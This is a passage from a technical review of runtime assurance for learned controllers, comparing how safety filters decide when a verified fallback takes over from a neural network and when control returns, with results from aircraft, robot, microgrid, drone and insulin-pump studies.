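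Guardrails completed all 14 test points. In one, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, the edge of a permitted area. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. For roughly the next 25 seconds, the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side, but with λ close to 1, the aircraft held its course along the boundary. A fallback that completed its 180-degree turn would have taken the aircraft back the way it came, so blending preserved much more of the usable airspace. When the pilot turned away from the fence in a later test, the pilot regained control within moments.

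The researchers limited the commanded force on the pilot to the permitted range of 0.2 to 4 times the force of gravity (g). When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of one g, because the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the simplified model. Capping the command slightly below 4 g would prevent this, but the pilot would lose some permitted manoeuvring in every hard turn.

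The altitude tests were the most conservative. The aircraft stayed within its limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed first against the ceiling and then against the floor. λ stayed below 1 throughout, which left the pilot with some control. But Singletary and colleagues report that the filter became active relatively far from the floor. As the pilot kept pushing, the aircraft also bobbed gently up and down while control shifted between pilot and backup. Giving the backup more control near the floor would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less authority there, and the researchers chose to accept it.

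## How is the switching boundary tuned, and what does each setting cost?

Engineers can require proof that the switching boundary stops every command that could make the machine unrecoverable. Alternatively, they can treat the boundary as an alarm threshold and accept some missed dangers if preventing them would cause too many false alarms.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) define the obligation exactly. The fallback must take over if the proposed command could bring the machine into an unsafe state during the next control period, or into an unrecoverable one by the end of it. A machine that starts in a recoverable state and follows this rule stays safe indefinitely. Engineers may move the boundary inwards, so that the fallback also takes over in other cases, but this reduces performance. Moving it outwards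 is never allowed, because the guarantee fails if the rule misses any of the required cases. The argument for this strictness is that nobody knows how often an unproved network will make mistakes. The proof doesn't depend on that rate, so it holds even during an attack on the network.

The threshold view uses exactly the numbers that the proof avoids. In *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems*, Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues consider a main system that fails with probability p₁ and a backup that fails with probability p₂. If the detector catches a share P_D of the main system's failures and raises false alarms in a share P_FA of the other cases, the whole system fails with probability

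p₁ − p₁(1 − p₂)·P_D + (1 − p₁)·p₂·P_FA

Suppose a network fails on 1,000 of every 100,000 trips, and a detector catches 90% of those failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses, about 106 trips still end in failure. A more sensitive detector, with 98% detection and 20% false alarms, lowers this to 41. But if the fallback fails once in 20 uses, the more sensitive detector leads to 1,059 failures, more than the 1,000 with no safeguard, while the less sensitive one leads to about 390. Gustafsson and colleagues show that the best threshold depends on the ratio p₂/p₁, so a less reliable fallback calls for stronger evidence before switching. Their formula assumes that the fallback is equally reliable whenever it takes over, but for a car approaching a wall, reliability depends on when the fallback takes over.

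False alarms reduce performance even when the fallback never fails. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates how many false alarms are tolerable for a monitor on a robot controlled by a large neural network. The monitor caught 88% of failures, but on average only after 133 steps. Acting on its alarms would have been beneficial overall only with a false-alarm rate below about 1%. The monitor was set for a 5% rate, and the actual rate on new runs was 7.25%.

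Aircraft provide the strongest case for counting false alarms. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots learned to ignore ground-collision warnings, or turned the systems off, because so many were false. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) found that false alarms persist in a NASA system adapted for light aircraft. The system prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, but when applied to recordings of over 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily on more than 30% of them, especially near airports.

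The two views are compatible if a proof sets the outermost boundary and a comparison of costs determines how far inside it to switch. This works only while the proof's model matches the machine, and the model did not match Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot.

### How far ahead to predict

The decision module is meant to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path. Every 50 milliseconds, it predicts where the robot would end up if the main controller's command were held for a set number of control steps, then checks whether a fallback could recover from there. In theory one step is enough, because the module checks again at the next step. Predicting further ahead makes the system switch earlier.

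In an invented example, a faulty command makes a robot drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and the fallback can recover from a deviation of up to 0.7 metres. The system switches to the fallback at about 0.68 metres with a one-step prediction and at 0.45 metres with a ten-step prediction. The earlier switch wastes space if the robot responds instantly. But if its motors take 0.4 seconds to respond, the robot drifts another 0.2 metres before it starts to recover. It then reaches nearly 0.9 metres with the one-step prediction, which is more than the fallback can recover from, and 0.65 metres with the ten-step prediction.

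Jäger and colleagues began with simulations that used the same equations as their proof. In each of 4,000 runs along random bends, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. One-step checks kept the robot within 0.98 metres of the path in every run.

They then used a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels, sensor noise and position updates only once a second, and finally the robot itself, on circles with radii of about 5, 2 and 1.1 metres. The table combines their results. The robot columns cover all three circles and three fallback options (slow, fast, or both).

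| Steps predicted | Time ahead | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Interventions on the robot | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The one-step rule was proved safe in the model, but it let the real robot end up more than 11 metres from its path. Ten steps worked best in the realistic simulation, where fifteen left more than half of the permitted metre of deviation unused. On the robot, the ten-step rule prevented every violation when only one fallback was available, so the fifteen-step rule switched earlier than necessary in those tests. When both fallbacks were available, only the fifteen-step rule prevented every violation.

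In these tests, the unused space is a better measure of what is lost with a longer horizon than the number of interventions. The ten-step horizon had the most interventions, 129, but 80 of them came from the widest circle, where the fallback took over at least 25 times in each test although the researchers injected no more than ten faults.

For the urban route, the researchers chose twelve steps as a compromise. They had trained the neural network to imitate a person driving the robot. It triggered only the three short interventions already mentioned, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path. There were no unprotected runs to show whether those interventions were necessary.

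Simulating the fallback for longer enlarges the permitted region. When the simulation has to be short, the method in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) can instead enlarge the set of known safe end states while the machine is running.

The gatekeeper method has another horizon, which limits how long the main controller may continue before a planned switch. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* tested the method on a simulated robot in a corridor, where a fast obstacle as wide as the corridor passed repeatedly and the only shelter was a side pocket. A rule that considered switching only at the next update, 0.1 seconds later, left the main controller in charge for 55% of steps, and the robot never reached its goal. Gatekeeper, searching up to ten seconds ahead, left it in charge for 87.5% of steps, and the robot reached its goal. These are averages over only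 five trials, and the main controller was conventional. A search that is too short or too coarse loses most of this benefit.

The constant β in the F-16's blending filter involves a similar choice, between early takeovers and sudden ones.

### Which fallbacks to use

Jäger and colleagues compared 24 versions of the same steering program as possible fallbacks. They divided the possible states into small cells and, for each version, counted the cells from which it would provably recover on any bend. The best version at 1 metre per second would provably recover from 752 cells, and the best at 1.5 metres per second from 664.

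In the idealised simulations, adding the slow fallback to the fast one gave the main controller the extra five centimetres of room described earlier. Average recovery time rose from 2.3 to 2.5 seconds. It stayed below the 2.8 seconds of the slow fallback alone because the slow fallback could pass control to the fast one as the robot neared its path.

On the real robot, the extra room came with more violations. At ten steps, there were three violations in 43 interventions with both fallbacks available and none in 86 with a single fallback. All three happened when the system switched directly to the fast fallback during a takeover. The same pair of fallbacks had stayed within 0.89 metres in ten realistic simulations on a winding path, so the problem had not appeared in simulation.

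The researchers had already limited the robot to changing fallbacks while it was heading back towards its path. Removing this restriction in the idealised simulations brought little benefit, shortening recovery by 0.05 seconds and raising the largest deviation from 0.967 to 0.977 metres.

The researchers also varied the hysteresis setting. The main controller regained control only once the robot was inside a small region around its path. The setting either left this region at full size or reduced its limit, on a mathematical measure of distance, to 90% or 80% of the full value. Changing the setting had no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed. With ten-step predictions, the average deviation under the fallback varied by at most 7 centimetres across the three settings. They attribute this to the fallback's recoverable set, which extends well beyond the region where control returns.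 However, they reported only deviations for this comparison, so the results do not show whether hysteresis reduced the number of switches.

A poor fallback can also hide the advantage of a less intrusive switching rule, as *Backup-Based Safety Filters* notes. Engineers who tune the boundary first may fit it to a fallback they later replace.

### How much sensor error to assume

Utilisation fell on the F1TENTH car when the assumed errors were larger. Excessive caution can also reduce safety, as Zongo and Wei (2026) found in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*.

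The researchers simulated about 65 delivery drones per run on crossing and merging routes. A neural network on each drone controlled whether it slowed down, held its speed or sped up. The researchers corrupted the satellite-navigation data by up to 60 metres in each coordinate, so that other aircraft seemed further away than they were. They defined a near-collision as two drones coming within 100 metres of each other.

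The safeguard assumes a maximum level of corruption between 0 and 1, calculates the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data, and gives the network that situation in place of the original data. At an assumed level of 0.7, it shifts each drone's position by 42 metres in each coordinate towards the other drone. The safeguard does not change the network's commands.

| Actual level of corruption | Near-collisions per run, original data | Near-collisions per run, corrected data (assumed level 0.7) |
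|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The correction reduced near-collisions by about 90% on average across all levels. An assumed level of 0.1 was too low to help much once the actual level reached 0.25. An assumed level of 1 again produced more near-collisions than the uncorrected network when navigation worked properly.

With 100 runs per setting, the increase from 0.02 to 0.08 means eight near-collisions instead of two, which could be chance. The similar result at an assumed level of 1 makes a real effect more likely. Drones that brake for traffic that isn't there may get in the way of the drones behind them, but the study did not isolate the cause.

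With the correction, near-collisions per run fell by 0.17 at a corruption level of 0.25 and rose by 0.06 when there was no corruption. If the effect is real, the correction would reduce total near-collisions only when navigation is corrupted in more than about a quarter of runs. Zongo and Wei suggest assuming corruption levels of 0.7 to 1 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs.

The researchers also tried a safety filter that used the same worst-case calculation to override the network's commands. It hardly reduced near-collisions at any assumed level of corruption. At an assumed level of 1, it changed almost every command when the actual corruption was low. The researchers argue that the filter, which looks only one second ahead, disrupted manoeuvres the network had learned to carry out over many steps.

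The override filter has a second setting, α, which determines how much weight it gives to closing speed. For two drones flying straight at each other, the safety margin is

d² − 100² − α·d·c

where d is the distance between them in metres and c is the closing speed in metres per second. At 300 metres and 20 metres per second, the margin is 74,000 if α is 1 second. If α is 20 seconds, it is −40,000, so the filter treats the drones as already unsafe although they are still ten seconds from coming within 100 metres of each other. With α at 20 seconds, the filter caused more near-collisions than flying without it. The setting made almost no difference when the safeguard corrected the network's data instead.

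Only the override filter can offer a formal guarantee, because it checks the command itself. Correcting the data works only if the network then produces a safe command. A regulator that required a proof might therefore have to accept the override filter, even though it performed worse in the tests.

### Boundaries from barrier certificates

Damare and colleagues derive the boundary from a barrier certificate, a function h of the machine's state that is negative in every unsafe state. While the fallback is in control, h cannot fall from positive to negative, so any state with a positive h is recoverable. Their system, BC-Simplex, estimates h one control step ahead and subtracts the largest possible error in that estimate. The fallback takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the machine could cross its operating limits within one step.

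The researchers tested BC-Simplex in a detailed simulation of a microgrid, a small power network that can run independently of the main grid. A neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts. To see how early the fallback took over, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over after an average of 127.4 steps, and the voltage would have crossed the limit after an average of 130.2. At 3.2 milliseconds per step, the fallback took over about 9 milliseconds before the violation would have occurred. Some of that time was necessary, because the fallback has to take over before a violation becomes unavoidable, which is slightly before it happens.

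The average voltage at switching was 0.46% below the limit, which left about a sixth of the permitted 3% rise unused. In 100 ordinary runs on each of three versions of the microgrid, the neural network never triggered the fallback. In the simplest version, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the fallback alone.

One-step checks worked on the microgrid but failed on the delivery robot, probably because the microgrid model was much more accurate. In the version used for the switching test, the model's voltages differed from those in the detailed simulation by 0.04% on average and 0.08% at most, well within the 0.46% margin. A real microgrid might differ more from the model.

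A shorter control period can move this boundary outwards without weakening the proof. The margin for movement during one step shrinks in proportion to the period, and in the version tested, the allowance for estimation error shrinks with the fifth power of the period. Halving the period would cut that allowance to 1/32 of its size, but the computer would have to finish every check in half the time.

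### A tuning procedure and its effect on the guarantee

These experiments suggest that engineers should first choose the fallback and prove what it can recover from. They can then inject faults in a simulator that includes effects missing from the proof, such as wheel slip and slow motors, and lengthen the prediction until the worst deviation stays within the limit. The delivery robot shows why they must repeat these tests on the real machine, with the same combination of fallbacks it will use in service.

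The next step is to run the learned controller without injected faults and replay each intervention in simulation to find the needless ones. These runs should include days when every sensor works well, since that is when the drone safeguard seemed to do harm. If engineers then shorten the prediction to recover some performance, they need to repeat the fault tests. They also need to test the final settings in fresh runs, because the setting that did best in one set of tests may have done so partly by luck. Even with no violations in 70 interventions at fifteen steps, the delivery robot could have a true failure rate of about 4% per intervention.

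Switching earlier preserves the original safety proof only if the system still performs the original one-step check. The rule that Jäger and colleagues used tests only the state at the end of a half-second prediction. In principle, a robot could pass through an unrecoverable state and return to a recoverable one within that time. If the network changed its command partway through, the fallback might then be unable to recover. Checking the next step as well as the tenth would close this gap in the model.

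It would not prove anything about the real robot, whose wheels slip in ways the model leaves out. Jäger and colleagues call their choice of horizon heuristic. They propose including wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the proof, which could replace a margin found by trial with a certified one.

Where such a proof is out of reach, engineers can offer a statistical guarantee instead. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) sets the alarm threshold from recorded examples and bounds the probability of a missed alarm by

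δ + 1/(N + 1) + D

where δ is the chosen miss rate, N is the number of recorded examples, and D measures how far conditions in use differ from those in the recordings. With δ at 5% and 99 examples, the bound is 6% plus D. Engineers can reduce the second term by collecting more data, but they may have no way to measure D in a new city or a new season.

A system can also adjust its margin as it runs. The method in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) widens the margin whenever a safety prediction is wrong by more than the margin, and narrows it slightly after every other step. With a target of one such error in 20 steps, it takes 19 good predictions to undo the widening caused by one error. If the error also led to a violation, the margin widens further in proportion to the violation's severity, scaled by a single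 parameter. This limits the frequency and severity of violations in the long run but still allows some, so the method is better suited to limits that can occasionally be exceeded, such as a speed limit, than to those where a single violation would be catastrophic.

The proof may also stop being valid, particularly if engineers used machine learning to obtain the barrier certificate. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence against the certificate while the machine is running. The monitor raises an alarm when its evidence score reaches 20, which keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. Designers can start with a higher threshold and lower it to 20 over the run, which prevents some early false alarms but delays detection of a real fault.

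Statistical guarantees also depend on errors occurring at random. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that errors introduced by an attacker who controls the measurements do not follow a known rate. A threshold tuned on ordinary sensor noise therefore gives no bound on how often the fallback takes over too late during an attack.

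## When should control return to the learned controller?

After the fallback takes over, the decision module must determine when to return control to the learned controller. Waiting too long wastes time under the slower fallback, but if control returns too early, the learned controller may repeat its mistake and cause rapid switching between the two.

Suppose a robot averages 1.0 metre per second under its learned controller and 0.5 under its fallback, and the fallback intervenes three times in every 100 seconds. If each intervention lasts 12 seconds, the robot covers 18 metres in 36 seconds under the fallback and 64 metres in the other 64 seconds under the learned controller, for a mean of 0.82 metres per second. If each lasts 1 second, the mean is 0.985 metres per second.

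Returning control early will probably cause more takeovers, but it would take 36 one-second takeovers in every 100 seconds to lose as much speed as three 12-second ones. If only speed mattered, the robot should return control quickly even if the network often repeats its mistake. The reason to wait is that switching can itself do harm. On the patrol drone of Desai and colleagues, about a quarter of emergency switches came too late, so a return rule that doubled the number of takeovers might have doubled the number of crashes.

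### How two stable controllers can be unstable together

An invented example shows why rapid switching can be dangerous. A machine has two errors, x and y, which should both be zero. At each step, controller A replaces x with 2y and sets y to zero, while controller B replaces y with 2x and sets x to zero. Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if they alternate at every step, with A going first from x = 0 and y = 1, the error moves back and forth between x and y and doubles each time, reaching 1,024 after ten steps.

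If each controller had to stay in charge for at least two steps, the errors would disappear. A dwell time works the same way, letting one controller finish correcting the machine before the other takes over. In a Simplex system, a correct decision module would also keep the error from growing past the edge of the recoverable set. The machine would then stay safe, but it might keep oscillating inside that set.

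### Five return rules

One option is never to return control automatically. Phan and colleagues explain that in the original Simplex systems, the main controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This avoids repeated switching, but the fallback has to finish the task or wait for help.

The decision module can wait for a **fixed dwell time** after the takeover, then return control if the learned controller's command passes the ordinary safety check. A looser version, called average dwell time, allows some quick switches as long as the average interval between switches is long enough.

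While the fallback drives, the decision module keeps checking the learned controller's proposed commands, and it returns control after enough of them pass in a row (30 on the F1TENTH car). One weakness is that the learned controller is responding to situations the fallback has created, often at low speed. Phan and colleagues' module instead simulates the learned controller and the machine together for a set number of steps, and returns control if no takeover would occur in that time. This requires a model of the machine and of everything the learned controller will sense.

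Some systems return control to the learned controller only after the machine enters a smaller region well inside the boundary where the fallback takes over. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues uses such a region, as does the simulated rover of Phan and colleagues. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The learned controller gets control back when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another takeover for the next four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

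The gap between the two distances is a drawback in narrow places. The rover is 0.2 metres wide, so the network can drive it down the middle of a 1.5-metre-wide corridor with 0.65 metres free on each side. But if one bad command triggers a takeover there, the rover can't get 0.81 metres from both walls, so the fallback stays in control until the corridor ends.

Damare and colleagues define their inner region for the microgrid by how quickly the safety margin h is changing. Control returns when h is at least m times its current change per step and the machine is at least m steps from its operating limits. If h is 0.5 and is changing by 0.1 per step, it meets the first condition with m set to 4 but not with m set to 10. The learned controller may change h faster than the fallback did, so the rule does not guarantee m steps without a takeover. A version that assumed the fastest possible change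 would guarantee this, but they warn that it might keep the fallback in control longer than desired.

**By planning ahead.** The decision module simulates possible futures under both controllers and returns control if that gives the best expected result.

These rules only have to avoid returning control when the decision module's check would require a takeover. They don't have to prove that the learned controller will behave well after the return, because the module continues to check every command. Phan et al. and Damare et al. therefore treat the return rule as a question of performance and allow it to be approximate. This reasoning depends on the check being correct. If the check sometimes misses a danger, every return gives the learned controller another chance to cause an accident.

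| Return rule | Needed for safety | Needed for stability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | A fallback that can keep the machine safe indefinitely | A fallback that is stable on its own |
| Fixed dwell time | A passed safety check when the time is up | Enough time for the slowest recovery |
| Run of safe commands | A passed safety check at the return | A run long enough for the machine to settle |
| Inner region | A region wholly inside the switching boundary | Enough room between the boundaries to delay the next switch |
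| Planning ahead | A separate safety check, since the forecasts may be wrong | A minimum time between switches, since a penalty only discourages them |

### A dwell time set by the slowest recovery

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* shows how much a fixed dwell time can reduce performance. The robot, a wheeled Clearpath Husky, delivers parcels and has to stay within 1 metre of its path. Its neural network learned from recordings of three conventional controllers and can drive at up to 1 metre per second. The fallback steers towards a point on the path one metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

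To set the dwell time, the researchers simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. They counted the robot as settled once it had stayed within 0.1 metres of the path for 1.5 seconds. The slowest recovery from any state in the permitted region took 12.45 seconds, which they used as the dwell time.

They then drove a simulated Husky round a curved track and a square one, 30 times for each controller. They also tested a network whose training they had stopped early so that it would make mistakes.

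| Controller | Average speed, curved track | Average speed, square track | Largest deviation, square track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.498 m/s | 0.490 m/s | 0.54 m |
| Fully trained network, unprotected | 0.544 m/s | 0.730 m/s | 1.38 m |
| Fully trained network, protected | 0.543 m/s | 0.492 m/s | 0.71 m |
| Undertrained network, unprotected | 0.784 m/s | 0.805 m/s | 2.75 m |
| Undertrained network, protected | 0.589 m/s | 0.500 m/s | 0.94 m |

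On the curved track, the fully trained network hardly needed the fallback and lost almost no speed. On the square track, it lost a third of its speed, which left it no faster than the fallback alone. The length of the straights, 7.5 or 10 metres, helps explain this loss. The fallback covers about 6.2 metres in 12.45 seconds, so after a takeover at a corner, the network would get control back with at most 1.3 or 3.8 metres left before the next corner.

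The unprotected network broke the 1-metre limit on the square track, so it is not a fair standard there. But one of the conventional controllers averaged 0.949 metres per second on that track and never strayed more than 0.73 metres, which shows that the robot could have driven safely at nearly twice its protected speed. The paper attributes the lost speed to the long dwell time and to a permitted region that was smaller than necessary, and traces both partly to the simple fallback.

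Even 12.45 seconds was not a proven worst case. The simulations predicted a maximum deviation of 0.68 metres, but the robot with the undertrained network deviated by 0.94 metres because the corners were sharper than any on the random paths. Recovery from such a corner might also take longer than predicted. The researchers suggest an average dwell time as a remedy. Waiting only until the robot settles, rather than for the longest time it might need, would avoid most of the delay after small errors. In idealised simulations of the later delivery robot, whose return rule depends on its position, recoveries averaged about 2.5 seconds.

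### Planning the return

Luo and colleagues argue that taking over and returning control are different kinds of decision. A takeover has to be fast, so it suits a simple rule based only on the present. The fallback can keep driving for a second or two before control is returned, which leaves time to consider what lies ahead.

They tested this on a simulated car that a camera-based neural network drives through traffic and changing weather. The fallback is the simulator's own autopilot. When the fallback is in control, the planner uses models of how weather, traffic and sensor faults develop to simulate 500 possible futures over the next three stretches of road. It scores each future, adding points for speed and subtracting them for the likelihood of a collision and for repeated switching. The switching penalty applies only to returning control to the neural network, so it never discourages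 a takeover by the fallback. The fallback also stays in control at junctions and roundabouts and during lane changes, whatever the planner recommends.

The researchers compared the planner with a system that never returned control and one that returned it whenever the network had the better immediate score. Each system drove four tracks 30 times. The table shows median travel times and the average number of returns per run.

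| Track | Never returns | Short-sighted rule | Planner | Returns, short-sighted rule | Returns, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 251 s | 129 s | 152 s | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Suburb | No run finished | 108 s | 111 s | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Motorway | 565 s | 427 s | 362 s | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Tunnel and city | 146 s | 117 s | 106 s | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Permanent takeover had its worst result on the suburban track. The autopilot could not complete that track in any of its 30 runs, so a system that stayed with the autopilot after switching to it could not either. Both systems that returned control to the learned controller finished every run.

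Without sensor faults, the planner was faster than the short-sighted rule on two tracks and slower on the other two. Its advantage was much clearer when the researchers blocked the car's central camera. With temporary blockages, the short-sighted rule failed to finish 21 of 120 runs and the planner failed to finish 3. With permanent blockages, the figures were 33 and 6. A network that has lost a camera may look adequate on the current stretch of road but fail on the next, and a rule based only on present conditions cannot account for that.

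Increasing the simulated futures per decision from 500 to 2,000 made the planner switch less often, but planning time rose from 0.94 to 3 seconds and the average trip from 197 to 231 seconds. Removing the switching penalty gave the best speed but led to collisions or unfinished runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be verified, because its forecasts come from data. They allow for a separate verified rule to trigger takeovers, and a safety guarantee would require one.

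### Retraining the network before it returns

A planner can avoid returning control where the network is likely to fail, but this does not change the network. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues is designed to correct the network while the fallback is in control.

At each step of an intervention, the network still receives the machine's state and proposes a command. The system simulates one step of this command instead of carrying it out. If the fallback could not have recovered from the resulting state, the command gets a large penalty. Otherwise, it gets the ordinary performance reward. The system adds the example to a pool of training data and updates the network by reinforcement learning. The researchers chose not to train the network to copy the fallback's commands, because it might then become as slow as the fallback.

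Three details made retraining work better. The pool of training examples starts with those from the network's original training, which makes learning more stable. The system also collects examples while the network is in control, although it updates the network only during interventions. It adds random variation to the commands in the training examples, so the network learns about alternative commands without the machine having to try them.

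The rover had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. It was in control for about 71,000 steps in total, and each of those steps produced one update. The researchers then tested the network without protection from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining, ending a run when the network output an unrecoverable command.

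| Network | Reached the target | Proposed an unrecoverable command | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| After 20,000 updates | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| After 50,000 updates | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| After 71,000 updates | 970 | 8 | 22 |
| Original training extended by 3 million updates | 879 | 78 | 43 |

Retraining during interventions achieved far more than ordinary training did with forty times as many updates. Phan and colleagues attribute this to where the examples come from. Ordinary training starts each run at a random place, while an intervention starts near the switching boundary, where the network has just made a mistake. The comparison is limited because the obstacles were the same in training and testing and the paper gives only one result for each amount of training. Results can vary considerably as training proceeds, since extending the ordinary training by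 71,000 updates made the network much worse, with only 668 runs reaching the target.

The artificial pancreas controls insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can make blood glucose dangerously low, and the controller cannot take back a dose, so the fallback turns off the pump. Keeping the pump off permanently would leave the patient without insulin. The decision module returns control to the learned controller if a simulation of the next ten steps predicts no further takeover.

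The researchers deliberately undertrained this network. Takeovers occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In separate tests without protection, the original network proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network did so in none. The retrained network's average total reward was 2.9 times as high, mainly because its runs lasted 500 steps instead of an average of 217. Its reward per step was only about a quarter higher. The paper also reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each involved at least one step under the fallback.

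Retraining in service requires an accurate model of the machine and enough computing power to train while driving. The fallback is still needed, because even the best rover network proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 runs.

### Returning control as evidence accumulates

Phan and colleagues measured the benefit of learning during interventions but proved no limit on how long the fallback would be needed. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, prove such a limit for linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus random noise. Each system has several operating modes, and the weights in each mode are unknown at first. One example is a patient who responds differently to each treatment in a series.

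An outside authority, such as a doctor, decides which mode comes next. The algorithm decides how long to stay in the current mode and which controller to use there, so this is not a complete Simplex return rule. Each mode has a fallback known to be stable, and a learned controller based on the data collected so far. On entering a mode, the algorithm uses the learned controller only if

(n + c)^(1/2 − ζ) ≥ log(2dt/δ)

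Here n is the number of steps spent in that mode so far, t is the total number of steps so far, d is the number of state variables, and δ sets the permitted probability of error. The constant c depends on the system, and ζ is a setting between 0 and 1/2. When control returns therefore depends on how much the algorithm has learned about the system, rather than on the system's current state.

Setting ζ to 1/4 gives the best overall bound, and the amount of data needed then grows as the fourth power of a logarithm. Between 10,000 steps and 100 million, the logarithm roughly doubles, so the limit on time under the fallback rises about 16-fold while the total time rises 10,000-fold. The fallback's share of the time therefore shrinks towards zero, but the constants may be large, so the proof does not guarantee a short wait in practice.

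The algorithm also calculates a dwell time from the data. A mode must last at least

ln(ρχ/α) / (−ln(1 − η))

steps. The controller reduces an energy-like measure of the error by at least a share η at each step, apart from the effect of noise, and α is the fraction of the squared error that may remain at the next switch. The ratios ρ and χ allow for the fact that the current and next controllers measure error differently. If both ratios are 4, α is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the measure has to shrink by a factor of 4 × 4/0.5 = 32, which takes 33 steps. Unlike the Husky's single worst case, this dwell time depends on the two modes involved.

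Chekan and colleagues express the performance loss as regret, the extra cost compared with an algorithm that knows the true dynamics from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most proportional to

M^(1/4) × S^(3/4) + B

where M is the number of modes, S is the number of switches and B is the number of unfavourable switches, those into a mode that costs more from at least some states. Sixteen times as many switches raise the first term only eightfold, so the loss per switch halves. But if a system alternates between two modes with different costs, at least half of its switches are unfavourable. B then grows as fast as S, and the bound no longer shows the loss per switch falling to zero.

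The proof assumes a good initial estimate of each mode. It bounds the average error, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping a robot away from a wall at every moment.

### Safe for ever but never finished

A system can return control promptly, stay safe and still never complete its task. Suppose a U-shaped wall stands between a robot and its goal. The network drives into the U for eight seconds, the fallback turns the robot round and drives it out for two seconds, and the network then drives straight back in. The robot never reaches its goal, although with the speeds from the first example, utilisation is 80% and average speed is 0.9 metres per second.

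A safety proof does not exclude this. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify general rules for drones that return control. Their safety rule has four conditions:

- The drone starts in a safe state, and either the learned controller is allowed to fly or the fallback can take over safely.
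- Under the learned controller, the drone stays safe until the next check, and the fallback can take over safely if that check fails.
- The fallback then keeps the drone safe for as long as it flies.
- Control returns only when the learned controller is again allowed to fly.

In one of their examples, a learned controller may fly a fixed-wing aircraft anywhere within a circle. If the aircraft leaves the circle, the fallback turns it to face the centre and flies it back. The learned controller can regain control once the aircraft is inside. The proof shows that the aircraft never leaves a larger circle around the first. If the learned controller were trying to reach a point just outside the smaller circle, the aircraft could keep leaving and returning until it ran out of fuel, and the proof would still hold.

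Slagel and colleagues have a separate rule for proving that the learned controller can regain control, but it shows only that at least one possible run leads back to a state in which the learned controller is allowed to fly, not that every run does. They also mention earlier work that counts a state as recoverable only if the fallback will eventually give control back. That rules out a permanent takeover but still allows an endless cycle of takeovers and returns. To prove that the task will be finished, engineers would also have to show something like a fixed minimum of progress towards the goal in every cycle, which none of the five return rules requires.

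Some designs make endless cycles less likely. After braking, the rover's fallback chooses a safe direction at random, so the network may approach the obstacle from a different side next time. Luo and colleagues' switching penalty counts against each further return, but it can end a cycle only by leaving the fallback in control. On the suburban track, the fallback never reached the end, so leaving it in control would stop the cycle without completing the track.

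Retraining changes the behaviour that keeps triggering the takeover, but a network can learn to avoid takeovers without reaching its goal. During the first 50,000 updates on the rover, unrecoverable proposals fell from 100 to 43, while runs that timed out rose from 35 to 50. A decision module could detect both problems by recording the machine's distance from its goal, and request a new route or human help when that distance stops shrinking.

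## Can a learned controller be trained to lose less under runtime assurance?

Retraining during interventions corrects a network already in service. Engineers can also train the network with the safeguard switched on before deployment, so that it learns which commands the safeguard allows, rather than train it alone and add the safeguard afterwards.

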